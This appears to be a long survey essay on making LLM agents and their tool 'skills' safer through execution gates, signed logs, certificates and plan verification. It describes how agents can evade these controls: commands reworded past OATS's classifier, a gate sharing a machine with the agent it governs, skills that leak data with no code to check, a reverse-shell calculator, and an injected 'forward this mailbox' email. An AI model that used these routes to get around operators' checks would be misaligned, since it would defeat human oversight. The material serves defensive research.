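The standards are the CIS Controls, which require that only authorised scripts can run, and the US government's NIST SP 800-53, which requires organisations to have rules about the software users install. An organisation could approve the downloaded script in the running example and still comply with both, so "forbidden" here means forbidden until someone with authority approves it. Taneja and Weber did not survey operators, and they acknowledge that there is no settled practice for applying these standards to agents.

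The 705 skills came from 135 publishers, but one company, oomol, published 506 of them, repeating the same installer line across its catalogue. The other 134 publishers contributed the remaining 199 skills, and 117 of them contributed only one each, so the practice is not confined to one vendor.

Taneja and Weber checked 100 of the 705 by hand and judged 92 correct detections (95% confidence interval 84.8% to 96.5%). In five of the eight errors, the command only reformatted the data it had downloaded. None of the 92 showed signs of malice. However, a single person made these judgements about Taneja and Weber's own product, and reading documentation is a poor way to catch a skilled attacker.

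A clean rating also doesn't establish that a skill is safe. *After the Party* (2026), a later study of the same three kinds of scanner, estimates from an audit that about 24% of the listings no scanner flagged should have been flagged. Some of the 705 could therefore be attacks that every scanner missed. But the rule found instructions to run downloaded code in 2.25% of the clean skills, compared with 1.73% of all skills. If it were mainly detecting malice, the rate should be lower among the clean skills.

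### How the gate decides

OATS is a gate that the host calls before carrying out each command. It assigns the command to one of 33 classes of consequence, such as writing documentation, changing a project's dependencies, reading credentials or running remote code. Each class has a pattern and a severity rank. OATS chooses the most severe class whose pattern the command matches, or "generic shell command" if none matches. For example, a command that writes a test file and reads a stored password counts as credential access, because that is the more severe class.

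This rule is deterministic, uses no language model, and takes only the text of the command as input, so a reassuring description in SKILL.md can't change the result. An auditor can run the same command through the same release later and get the same class. Checking the actual command also matters because agents improvise. Of 144 commands that an agent ran while following skills' instructions, only two appeared word for word in those instructions.

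OATS then decides whether the command may run by checking a ledger of trust, which it keeps for each pair of resource and class. An agent can thus be free to edit documentation in one repository and still need approval to change dependencies there. When a pair is new, the gate holds the command until a human approves or rejects it. Each approval adds one to a counter, which a rejection resets to zero. After ten approvals in a row, the gate no longer requires approval for that pair, although Taneja and Weber themselves consider ten far too few. Commands in 13 of the classes, including credential access and running remote code, always need approval.

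That last rule is hard to reconcile with the argument for local policy, because Pheo built the list of 13 classes into the product and operators can't change it. The startup that would let its agent run a vendor's installer unattended therefore gets the same treatment as the bank.

Other designs give the operator or user more control. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a system that compares each tool call with the skill's declared permissions and asks the user when a permission is missing, the arguments fall outside the declared limits, or the permission is dangerous. Metere's host, which also checks certificates, lets the operator write rules about permissions and arguments in a file that the model cannot reach.

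### What happened with a live agent

For a live test, Taneja and Weber picked 54 skills, one per publisher, that had passed every scan but documented an action in one of the 13 classes. In a disposable container, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 had up to four turns to install each skill and confirm that it worked. It issued commands for 53 of the skills. With 23 of them it attempted an action in one of the 13 classes, and the gate stopped all 23. In an earlier run the agent had attempted such an action with only 4 of 54 skills, probably in large part because it could not execute commands and never installed anything.

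The number of attempts is more informative than the perfect record of stopping them. It shows that an agent will often attempt actions that many organisations would want to review, even with no attacker involved, though the sample is small (95% confidence interval 30% to 58%). The perfect record follows largely from the design, because the gate always stops commands in the forbidden classes, and its own rule appears to have determined which commands belonged to them. A dangerous command that the rule misclassified would not be among the 23. Taneja and Weber checked 50 held commands by hand and found 49 in the right class, which suggests that such mistakes were uncommon in this test.

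The gate added a median of 67.6 milliseconds per call, nearly all of it spent starting a process, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. The demand on human attention is greater, at 3.2 interruptions per skill. Letting generic shell commands run unattended would have reduced this to 0.5. But the generic class also includes commands that the rule fails to recognise, so this setting makes the operator more dependent on the rule's accuracy.

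The rule is inaccurate when someone tries to evade it. Taneja and Weber built a benchmark of 59 commands reworded without changing their effect, and the rule recognised 75% of them. Its average recognition rate across the eight kinds of rewording was only 52%, and an attacker can choose whichever kind works best. The gate is also not protected from the agent it governs, because both run on the same machine and the product has no operating-system safeguard. Taneja and Weber say they designed it for agents that improvise, not for adversaries who know the rule.

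Some harm also never appears in a command that the gate could recognise. Taneja and Weber describe a kind of skill that sends data to an address its author wrote into the instructions, and it contains no code block for the gate to classify. Malicious scripts are a problem too, because the gate receives only the command that starts a script. It presumably could not distinguish the fake calculator with the reverse shell from a real one. The kind of script analysis Metere proposes could tell them apart.

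### Signed records as evidence

A gate can also produce evidence of what happened. OATS signs a receipt for every decision and includes a digest of the previous receipt, so any later edit to the history breaks the chain of digests. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) bases its entire scheme on such records. Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore and tested their own prototype.

In their scheme, a contract fixes in advance what the agent may do and for how long. The model proposes an action, and a gateway allows or denies it and signs the decision. Only a separate component holds the credentials to change anything, and it carries out an allowed action only after a recorder has signed an entry for it. A validator then checks that every recorded change has a matching permission, that denied actions had no effect, and that nobody has altered the entries. If all these checks pass, the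 gateway signs a certificate for the run. Unlike the certificates Metere proposes, this one describes a single run and doesn't exist until the run is over.

The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. It rejected every bypassed or altered record in the tests, which Rhodes and Kang acknowledge is true by construction. They also prove a bound on the chance that an attacker can produce a valid record for a run that violated one of the scheme's guarantees:

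chance ≤ (a negligible term) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

The negligible term covers forged signatures and broken hash functions. The other terms are the chances that a change goes unrecorded (ε₁), that the run depended on an undeclared input (ε₂), and that the recorder's clock fails (ε₃). Rhodes and Kang give no figures for these. The most worrying is ε₁, which is small only if no other program can make changes. That is hard to ensure on an ordinary laptop, where a skill's script can write directly to the disk.

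A signed log can still be missing actions, because a signature shows only that nobody changed the entries it contains. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore asks for a second record that the agent does not write. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed something in the chat just before an email with an attachment went to a press address. The mail gateway's log shows that the email was delivered. But a separate server issues approvals, each for a specific recipient and attachment, and it has no record of one for this email. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim. If the server had lost its log for that hour, nobody could tell whether the email had been approved.

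*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes a similar bundle of evidence for each action, which a reviewer can replay without access to the vendor's live system. Such records help an auditor, but only after the attachment has reached the press. Rhodes and Kang also point out that a valid record shows only that a run stayed within its contract, so a harmful action that the contract allowed will still have a valid record.

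### The certifier's reply

An advocate of certificates can answer that in Necula and Lee's scheme the receiver decided what was permitted. An agent tool's certificate can respect local rules in much the same way. Let *E* be the effects the tool can have, *D* its declared permissions and *L* the permissions that the local rules allow. The certificate establishes that *E* ⊆ *D*. The installing machine checks that *D* ⊆ *L* by comparing two lists. Together, these give *E* ⊆ *L*. If the tool declares permission to run downloaded code, and the startup's list includes that permission but the bank's does not, the startup accepts the tool and the bank refuses it, even though the certificate is the same.

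Comparing declarations with a local list would also discourage authors from declaring more than they need, because they would lose users if they did. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) allows such excess because it doesn't break containment and operators can spot it.

The reply answers much of the argument from the 705-skill study. Taneja and Weber found those skills by classifying text, without running anything. An installer that applied the same rule to the same text could have warned the bank before the agent's first action. The study is good evidence against reporting "clean" to an operator, but it gives little evidence that installation is too early to check.

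Policies can also express much more than a list of permissions. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felten, 2001) shows how to formalise rules about the order in which a program calls the host, the conditions that must hold before each call, and the logging of all output. A program can satisfy such a rule by making the check itself, and the proof then shows that no path through the code skips it. The repaired packet filter did this by testing the packet's length before reading. A payment tool could likewise compare each amount with a limit supplied by the host, and its certificate could show that it never pays without making that comparison.

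### What installation leaves open

Even with such a certificate, the result of the comparison depends on the amount, which the model chooses at run time. *Sapien* (2026) illustrates this with the request "Pay my Acme invoice". The system's policy for this request blocks paying before the agent has read the list of invoices, paying a different vendor, and paying an amount that doesn't match what the agent read. None of these details exist when the user installs the payment tool. At that point, the user can only decide whether the tool may make payments, perhaps within fixed limits.

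A decision that coarse is either too strict or too generous. Pandey and colleagues found evidence of network access in 31% of the listings they studied, and of credential access in 13%. A machine that refused every tool with network access would lose almost a third of the catalogue. If it accepts such a tool, the permission usually carries over to later sessions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a "consent gap", in which a user approves a skill once and the approval covers whatever the agent can do in all later sessions. By then, a hosted tool may be running different code.

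Other rules depend on what has already happened. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that must not send any recipient more than a fixed amount per day, and must send nothing further once the user revokes its access. To enforce the cap, a gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of *v* only if

spent + *v* ≤ cap.

If an agent can send at most 500 and has already sent 420, a transfer of 80 is allowed and a transfer of 100 is not. If the agent has two payment tools, each can have a valid proof that it stays within the cap, yet together they can send twice that amount. The host has to keep the total because neither tool has a record of the other's payments.

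Ray also proves which rules such a gate can enforce, assuming that it has accurate facts and must never interfere with an agent that is following the rule. Any violation of the rule must happen at a definite moment, and the gate must be able to detect that moment from the proposed action and its record of past ones. The daily cap meets both conditions, but "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not, because the gate has to allow or block the payment before anyone can know whether the confirmation will come.

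A gate therefore needs to record the right information about past actions, as well as check each action at the right time. OATS classifies each command separately and its ledger counts approvals, so it could not enforce Ray's cap. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a mobile network agent that shifts capacity away from the emergency services in small steps. Each step passes its own check, but together the steps leave the emergency services short of capacity for longer than the rules allow. A gate could prevent this only if its policy included that time limit and it kept track of the steps already taken.

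## The case for proving the agent's plan from tool contracts

Two payment tools that each respect a daily cap can exceed it together, and some researchers think most of the risk from agents comes from such combinations. They want to verify the agent's plan before any tool runs. The plan consists of the tool calls the agent intends to make and the data that will pass between them. Each tool would need a tool contract, a formal statement of what the tool requires, what it guarantees and how sensitive its data are.

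### An email that reveals an appointment

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) describes an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. It has three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message. The user adds a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., the user agrees, and the agent notifies the user's colleagues in an email that mentions the appointment.

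There was no attacker, and each tool worked correctly. A containment proof for `send_email` would not have helped, because sending email is that tool's declared behavior.

To find rules that would prevent this, Doshi and colleagues use a hazard analysis method common in aviation. They list the people the agent affects, what those people value, and how the agent could cause them a loss. The user values privacy, and the other attendees value prompt notice of changes. This leads to two formal rules:

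- Only an event's attendees may learn its details. Anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain information that its recipient may not learn, unless the user confirms its release.
- After each call to `update_event`, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

The first rule restricts where information may flow, and the second restricts the order of calls. The host would enforce both from outside the model, blocking some flows, requiring others, allowing others automatically, and asking the user about the rest.

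The two rules can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest one cautious policy, which blocks `send_email` once the agent has called `list_events`. But the agent has to list events to find a scheduling conflict, so this policy would also block the notice that the second rule requires. Hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email would work better, as would a fixed template with only the meeting's title and new time. Without such measures, anything the model writes may derive from anything it has read, so a strict host would have to treat every email as private and ask the user each time.

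### Labels and a bounded check

A host can apply these rules only if it can identify which data are private and which tools send data out. MCP servers can already annotate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool reaches outside its local environment (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*). By March 2026 there were five open proposals for more annotations, including a draft by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity.

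The existing annotations are optional hints. Doshi and colleagues would make three labels mandatory: the tool's permissions (such as reading, writing or executing), whether its data are confidential, and whether its outputs are verified or untrusted. The host could then block any flow of confidential data to a tool labelled as writing externally. A server can also label data as uncertain, for example when it can't determine whether they identify a person, and the host then asks the user.

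Doshi and colleagues checked the idea on a model of the calendar agent written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser runs a bounded search, as Metere's scheme does. It quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside email, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants. This shows that the rules are consistent and strong enough for these three tools. However, Doshi and colleagues assumed that every label in the model was correct, did not include a language model in the test, and had yet to build the component that would intercept real tool calls.

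### Why safe tools can be unsafe together

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a system built from secure parts can be insecure. One security property, noninterference, requires that what an outsider observes does not depend on secret inputs. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), Daryl McCullough showed in 1987 that connecting systems with this property can produce a system without it. The same is true of the related property that an outsider cannot deduce the secret inputs.

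A small example, adapted from one by Wittbold and Johnson in the same work, shows how this happens. The first program picks a random bit *x* and reports it on a private channel. It then reads a bit *y* from the private channel and publishes *x* ⊕ *y*, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Because *x* is random, the published bit tells an outsider nothing about *y*. The second program reads a secret bit *s* and the bit *x*, and replies on the private channel with *y* = *x* ⊕ *s*. It publishes nothing, so it cannot leak anything by itself. When the two programs are connected, the published bit is

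*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* ⊕ (*x* ⊕ *s*) = *s*.

The outsider can now read the secret directly.

The leak depends on feedback, since *x* goes from the first program to the second and *y* comes back. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback. Agents have feedback at every step, because the result of each tool call enters the model's context and influences the next call.

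Some stronger properties still hold when systems are combined. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness and shows that a system built from restrictive parts is itself restrictive. *Hypercontracts* (2021) develops a theory of contracts that covers information flow and derives a combined system's contract from those of its parts. Tool authors could in principle prove such properties. But McCullough's theorem requires every component to be restrictive, and the component that connects an agent's tools is a language model, which nobody can currently prove is restrictive.

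Permission for one tool to read private files and for another to contact outside servers may each be acceptable, but an agent with both tools can send the files out. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that no list of approved agents can contain both members of a pair exactly when that pair is safe. Suppose agent A1 is dangerous only with B1, and A2 only with B2. The pairs A1–B2 and A2–B1 are safe, so all four agents must be on the list. But then the list also approves the dangerous pair A1–B1. A stricter list could leave out B1 and B2, but that would exclude agents that are harmless in most combinations.

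*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such combinations are among 1,520 skills from ClawHub. The researchers defined ten forbidden combinations of permissions and used text patterns to infer each skill's permissions. The 651 skills that contained no forbidden combination on their own form 211,575 pairs, and the scan found a forbidden combination in 22.25% of those pairs. After people audited 200 of the matches, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all matches were real risks. Under a further assumption, that is about 4% of pairs.

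Two other results from this study suggest that combinations of tools may not be the main problem. By the same rough scan, the other 869 skills, more than half of the total, each contained a forbidden combination on their own. Wang and colleagues also asked models to download and run a program with different skills installed. The models complied most often with no skills installed, presumably because the host's built-in tools were enough. A check on combinations therefore has to include those built-in tools.

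### How Soteria verifies a plan

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system that verifies a plan against contracts and then supervises its execution. Each tool *a* has a precondition *P*ₐ on its inputs and a postcondition *Q*ₐ on its results. A payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number. Separate policy rules cover sequences of calls. One rule for an airline agent forbids it to cancel a reservation unless it has checked that the passenger has not yet flown any part of the trip:

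∀*c* : Cancel. ∃*c*′ : No-Flown. *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ *c*′.id = *c*.id ∧ *c*′.result = true.

In words, every cancellation *c* must follow a call *c*′ to the tool No-Flown that returned "true" for the same reservation. Another rule requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the model cannot make it up.

When a user asks for something, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a graph of states. Each transition between states makes at most one tool call and may have a guard, a condition that must be true for the plan to take that transition. A simplified plan for cancelling a reservation looks like this:

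```
LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Resv(id); go to CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.created, now); go to CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24, go to DO_CANCEL
              otherwise, go to NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    Cancel(id, reason); go to DONE
```

For each state *s*, Soteria computes a formula Σ(*s*) that describes everything that can be true when the plan arrives there. Each transition adds its guard and the postcondition of the tool it calls. Where several transitions lead to the same state, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". It then uses an automated program verifier called Dafny to check three things:

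- Every call meets its tool's precondition. If the plan calls tool *a* in state *s* under guard *g*, then Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* must imply *P*ₐ.
- The plan cannot get stuck. Every state must be reachable, and in every state at least one guard must be true. In CHECK_RULES this holds because the booking is either at most 24 hours old or older.
- Every path obeys the policy rules. Dafny reasons about an imaginary log of the calls along each path, and the rules must hold for the log when the path ends.

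The plan above fails the policy check because, on the path to DONE, the log contains a cancellation but not the earlier call to No-Flown that the rule requires. Soteria reports the broken rule to the model, which has up to eight retries to repair the plan. The repaired plan calls No-Flown first and cancels only if it returns "true". The packet filter that read at offset 64 needed the same kind of repair.

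Larger plans can reuse sub-plans that Soteria has already verified, and the verifier then needs only each sub-plan's contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when sub-plans were available, versus 38 of 60 without them.

A verified plan can also cover obligations that a gate cannot enforce, such as Ray's rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. A plan verifier can check that every path with a payment also contains a confirmation. The guarantee applies only if the agent follows the plan to its end.

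By default, the model receives the plan as a flowchart of remaining steps but may choose other calls. A monitor checks each call against the contracts and rules and blocks any violation. If a plan still fails verification after the last retry, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor. A strict mode allows only fully verified plans and only the calls they contain.

### What Soteria gains and costs

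He and colleagues tested their own system with four models on 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and command lines. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three other guardrails, one that uses a language model as a judge and two that monitor rules. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with the strongest and the smallest of the four models.

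| Model and benchmark | Unguarded, with or without violations | Unguarded, no violations | Best other guardrail, no violations | Soteria, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5 | 46.5 | 38.6 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
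| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 11.6 |

Soteria had no violations with any model, largely because its monitor blocks calls that break the same rules used to count violations. Checking each action when it happened prevented most of the violations, and the proofs contributed little. He and colleagues tested this on the airline tasks by adding Soteria's components one at a time. GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan, 10 after verification was added, 12 after sub-plans were added, and none after the monitor was added. With Gemini 3 Flash, the counts were 27, 24, 22 and 0.

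Verification alone also explains little of the rise in completed tasks, which is the more interesting result. It raised success from 44% to 46% with GPT-5.4-mini and left it at 32% with Gemini. Much of the gain seems to come from having a plan at all, and from having a way to continue after the monitor blocks a call. On the retail tasks, the unguarded Opus agent made the change in only 57% of the cases that required one, and it handed 23 tasks to a human. In one of those, it looked up the customer, the order and the product, then gave up without making the exchange. With a plan that specified the next step, the Opus agent always made the change.

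This contrasts with an earlier study cited in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". Soteria's results suggest that a plan reduces the problem by offering a safe route. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, and Soteria's advantage also needs replication. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success, against 48.0% for the best rule monitor, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

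Soteria also finishes fewer tasks than an unguarded agent. On Toolathlon, the unguarded Opus agent finished 13 of the 43 tasks, 5 of them without a violation, while Soteria finished 8. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the unguarded agent finished 7, 2 of them without a violation, and Soteria finished 4. Whether the lost tasks matter depends on the rules. Many of the Toolathlon rules concern good habits, such as reading a file back after writing it, and a user may care more about getting the task done than about following them perfectly.

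Planning also costs money. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost about four times as much as without a guardrail, because Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and on those Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent with all four models.

### Checking workflows and generated programs

Other projects verify workflows, which are plans that an agent can reuse for many tasks. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Most steps are instructions to a model, so the proofs assume that the model can produce suitable output whenever a step receives suitable input. Under that assumption, Lean checks that earlier steps supply everything each later step needs. In one faulty workflow, a step had to verify a software fix using evidence that an earlier step had found but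 could not pass on.

Workflows that passed this check performed better. Wang, Huang and colleagues compared six workflows for each of two benchmarks, three that passed and three that failed, using five models. On 50 hard software problems, the passing workflows solved 58.3% and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the passing workflows scored 9.1 percentage points higher. Workflows that pass may also be better written in other ways, so this does not show that verification caused the gain. A language model wrote the conditions for each step, and a manual review found errors in 2.47% of them, none of which changed a verdict. The guarantee covers whether a workflow is coherent, not whether it is safe.

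*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks the structure of a workflow and ignores what the model writes. It extracts a graph of the workflow from code written for any of four popular agent frameworks. To find out whether an agent could delete an account without human approval, for example, it removes all the approval steps from the graph, searches for a path from the start to the deletion tool, and shows the developer any path it finds. The search is exhaustive, and the structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps.

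Xavier and colleagues examined 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, such as a drafted email that the agent could never send, and 10 had no human approval step. They wrote these workflows themselves and included defects on purpose, so the figures don't measure how common such defects are. They ran no live agents, so the effect on completed tasks is unknown. The tool recognises approval steps in one framework by looking for "human" in the name, so a careless or hostile developer could easily cause it to misidentify them.

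The proposal closest to proof-carrying code is computer scientist Erik Meijer's 2025 paper *Guardians of the Agents*. It proposes that the model write a complete program of tool calls before reading any outside data, and that the host verify the program before running it. An instruction in an email, such as "forward this mailbox to me", then arrives too late to add a step. A misleading tool description could still influence the program while the model is writing it, so the host also applies rules about data flow. One rule rejects any program in which fetched emails can reach the body of a message to an outside address.

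Meijer also shows that a contract can easily be too weak. Suppose a user wants to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the contract requires only that both files are gone afterwards. A program that deletes every text file meets this contract. The contract also needs a frame condition, which requires everything else to stay unchanged. The verifier then rejects the program.

In a later talk, *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (AI Engineer, 2026), Meijer credits the idea to proof-carrying code and works through an example in Lean. The model, as the code's producer, supplies a program with a proof, and the host checks the proof. The example program reads a file and counts its characters, and the proof shows that the program never requests a deletion, whatever the file contains. But the proof would still be valid if the component that performs the read secretly deleted files.

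Meijer acknowledges that nobody had formally measured how planning this way affects an agent's success. It probably makes the agent somewhat less successful when the right next step depends on information it has yet to read. A fixed program can branch on a booking's age, but it cannot have a branch for every reasonable request in an email.

### What a verified plan takes for granted

A proof about a plan is only as reliable as the tool descriptions it uses. He and colleagues explicitly assume that whenever a call meets a tool's precondition, the tool satisfies its postcondition. This was reasonable in their experiments, where the tools came with the benchmarks, but it is much less reasonable for third-party tools.

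Suppose No-Flown has a bug and returns "true" whenever the airline's server fails to respond. The plan's proof is still valid and the monitor finds the required call in its log, so the agent may cancel a ticket that the passenger has already partly used. Soteria checks postconditions while the agent runs and halts if one fails, but it can only compare a call's inputs with its result. The fake calculator with the hidden reverse shell would pass this check because it returns the right number. Adding a frame condition stating that the calculator changes nothing else would not help, because the plan verifier would assume the condition was true.

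*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) measures how much the quality of such descriptions matters. In its system, every piece of data carries a list of the places it may go, and a result derived from several pieces may go only where all of them may go. If a confidential report may go to the screen or a local file, and a web page may also go into an outside email, then a summary of both may go only to the screen or a local file. The rule is sound for data flows the system can observe, but it depends on the descriptions to specify how each tool should be treated. The system blocked all the attacks in the test with descriptions written by experts, and 27.3% with naive ones.

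Doshi and colleagues concede the same point about their labels. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but labels from an open market would need certification or some other basis for trust. They suggest that some labels may eventually be verifiable against a tool's code. Proving the plan therefore still requires tool certificates as an input.

Metere's proposed containment proofs could supply part of a contract, enough to expose the fake calculator. They would not show that No-Flown gives the right answer, because that requires a proof about what the code computes and accurate data from the airline. No analysis of the calendar tool's code could show that a particular appointment is private, because that depends on the user and on who will read the email.

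## Which properties hold whatever the model does

A plan verifier needs reliable facts about each tool, and certificates can supply only some of them. Whoever certifies a tool doesn't know which model will call it, what the user will ask for, which other tools the host will load, or what text an attacker will plant in a web page. So a certified property has to hold for every sequence of calls and every input. Some of what users most want to know about a tool can't be certified this way.

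### The for-every-caller test

Compiler researchers already have a precise form of this test. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, define it for a program component that will run together with someone else's hostile code, and they call it robust satisfaction. For a tool *T* and a property π, the condition is

∀*C*. ∀*t*. *C*[*T*] ⇝ *t* ⇒ *t* ∈ π.

- *C* is the caller, meaning everything that can influence the requests the tool receives: the model, the user, the other tools and any attacker. "∀*C*" means "for every caller".
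- *C*[*T*] is the caller and the tool running together.
- *t* is a trace, the record of events in one run, such as calls, replies, file writes and network requests. *C*[*T*] ⇝ *t* means that the combination can produce this record.
- π is the set of traces that the property allows, so *t* ∈ π means that the run obeyed the property.

No caller can make the tool break the property. *Secure Composition of Robust and Optimising Compilers* (2023) treats the caller as an attacker that can be any program and use any feature of the programming language.

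The property must concern only the tool's own actions. For example, "this tool never deletes a file" can pass, but "files never disappear" fails for every tool because some callers have a shell and can delete files without using the tool.

The proof also has to consider everything a caller can do. Abate and colleagues give the example of a cryptographic library whose interface cannot reveal a server's private key. If developers link it into a C program with a memory error, an attacker can exploit the error to read the key from memory. An agent with a shell creates a similar problem, since it may be able to read a tool's stored password or edit the tool's script. A proof that considers only calls through the tool's interface is of little use unless the host blocks these other routes.

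A proof can rely on a precondition only if the tool or the host enforces it, because the model may violate it. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount, but a model can still request a payment of −50, so the tool or the host has to reject such calls. The packet filters of 1996 also had a precondition, which the kernel made true before every call.

A handful of well-known models make most of the calls, so one could object that the test is too strict. If a tool caused no trouble with any of them in a million trials, that would be good evidence in its favour, but only for those models and the kinds of requests the testers tried. A host should therefore label it as a test result.

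### Properties that can pass

A well-written tool can satisfy each of the following properties for every caller.

| Property | What the certificate would state | What the guarantee still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The tool never reads or writes memory outside its permitted areas | The language's runtime and any native libraries |
| Containment | Every effect of the tool is within its declared permissions | Correct rules for library functions |
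| Limits on time and spending | Each call ends within *N* steps, and total payments never exceed a cap | The speed of the machine, and safe storage for the running total |
| Correct results | Every reply meets a written specification | The specification, and the accuracy of any outside data |
| No data kept between calls | Nothing the tool stores outlasts the call | Any servers the tool contacts, which may keep data themselves |
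| Separation of secret and public data | Changing a secret input never changes a public output | Timing and other side channels |

Some of these properties conflict. A payment tool that stores nothing between calls can't track total spending, so the host or the payment provider has to enforce the spending cap.

Correctness also covers only what the tool does with the input it receives. A certificate for the calculator skill could show that it evaluates every expression correctly. But if the user asks for 17% of 2,340 and the model enters `2340*1.7`, the tool correctly returns 3978, when the user needed 397.8.

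### One run or several

An observer can judge most of these properties from the record of a single run. For example, if a tool with permission only to read files writes to one, the record includes the write. Noninterference, the separation of secret and public data, requires more than one run's record because it depends on what the tool would have published if the secret had been different. If a tool publishes the number 7, the record doesn't show whether a different secret would have changed that number.

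Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that mechanisms that watch a program and stop it before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation happens at a definite moment. Ray found the same limit for payment gates. Separation isn't a safety property, so no gate can enforce it exactly.

A gate can instead enforce a stricter rule. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message once it has read a file, much like the cautious calendar policy that Doshi and colleagues suggest. Schneider's rule also blocks harmless messages, and it works only if someone has listed every way the program can read a file or send a message.

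Theorem provers are not subject to Schneider's limit because they analyse the code, and so cover all its possible runs at once. This gives certificates an advantage over action-by-action checks, because a proof can establish that a tool keeps secret data out of its public output without banning all sending.

In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider call a property of the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. They identify a class, *k*-safety, in which *k* runs are always enough to demonstrate a violation, and show that the usual proof technique for single runs also works for this class. For a strict form of separation, *k* is 2, so the prover considers two copies of the tool running side by side with the same public inputs but different secrets, and shows that their public outputs stay equal.

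Weaker definitions of secrecy can accept a program even when a more specific version of it leaks the secret. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, with the choice left open. It meets such a definition because its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the first program couldn't do, yet it leaks the secret every time. A containment proof can safely use a description of a tool that allows more behaviour than the real code has, but this isn't always safe for a secrecy proof unless it uses a strict definition, such as the one with two copies.

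Averages are hyperproperties too. "The mean response time over all runs is under one second" may be true of a tool in general, but a caller who sends only the slowest requests will see a worse average. A limit on each call avoids this problem. Schneider adds that a gate can't guarantee a maximum wait in seconds, because it can stop a program but can't stop time passing. A host can kill a slow tool but can't make it answer. A certificate can show that the tool answers within a given number of steps, but how long those steps take depends on the machine's speed.

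### What Rice's theorem rules out

According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider apply this to security in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006). Deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever perform a forbidden action is as hard as the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. So no installer can correctly tell for every possible tool whether it will stay within its declared permissions.

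Certification is still possible because a checker may reject programs it can't judge. Hamlen and colleagues consider the rule that a program must eventually stop. No checker can decide this in general, but one can decide the stricter rule that a program must stop within 100 steps. In 100 steps a program can read at most 100 input symbols, so the checker could try every possible input. Even with only two symbols there are 2^100 inputs, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so this check is decidable but impractical. The packet-filter policy ensured that programs stop with little computation, by requiring every branch to go forward.

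The author can also supply the proof, which a checker can verify even when no algorithm is guaranteed to find one. However, a checker will reject some safe tools, as Metere's analysis does with scripts that use `eval`. Dantas and colleagues found no approach in their 38 studies that was sound, complete, scalable, grounded in the meaning of the task and still useful. No analysis of arbitrary code can fully achieve all five.

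### Properties that fail

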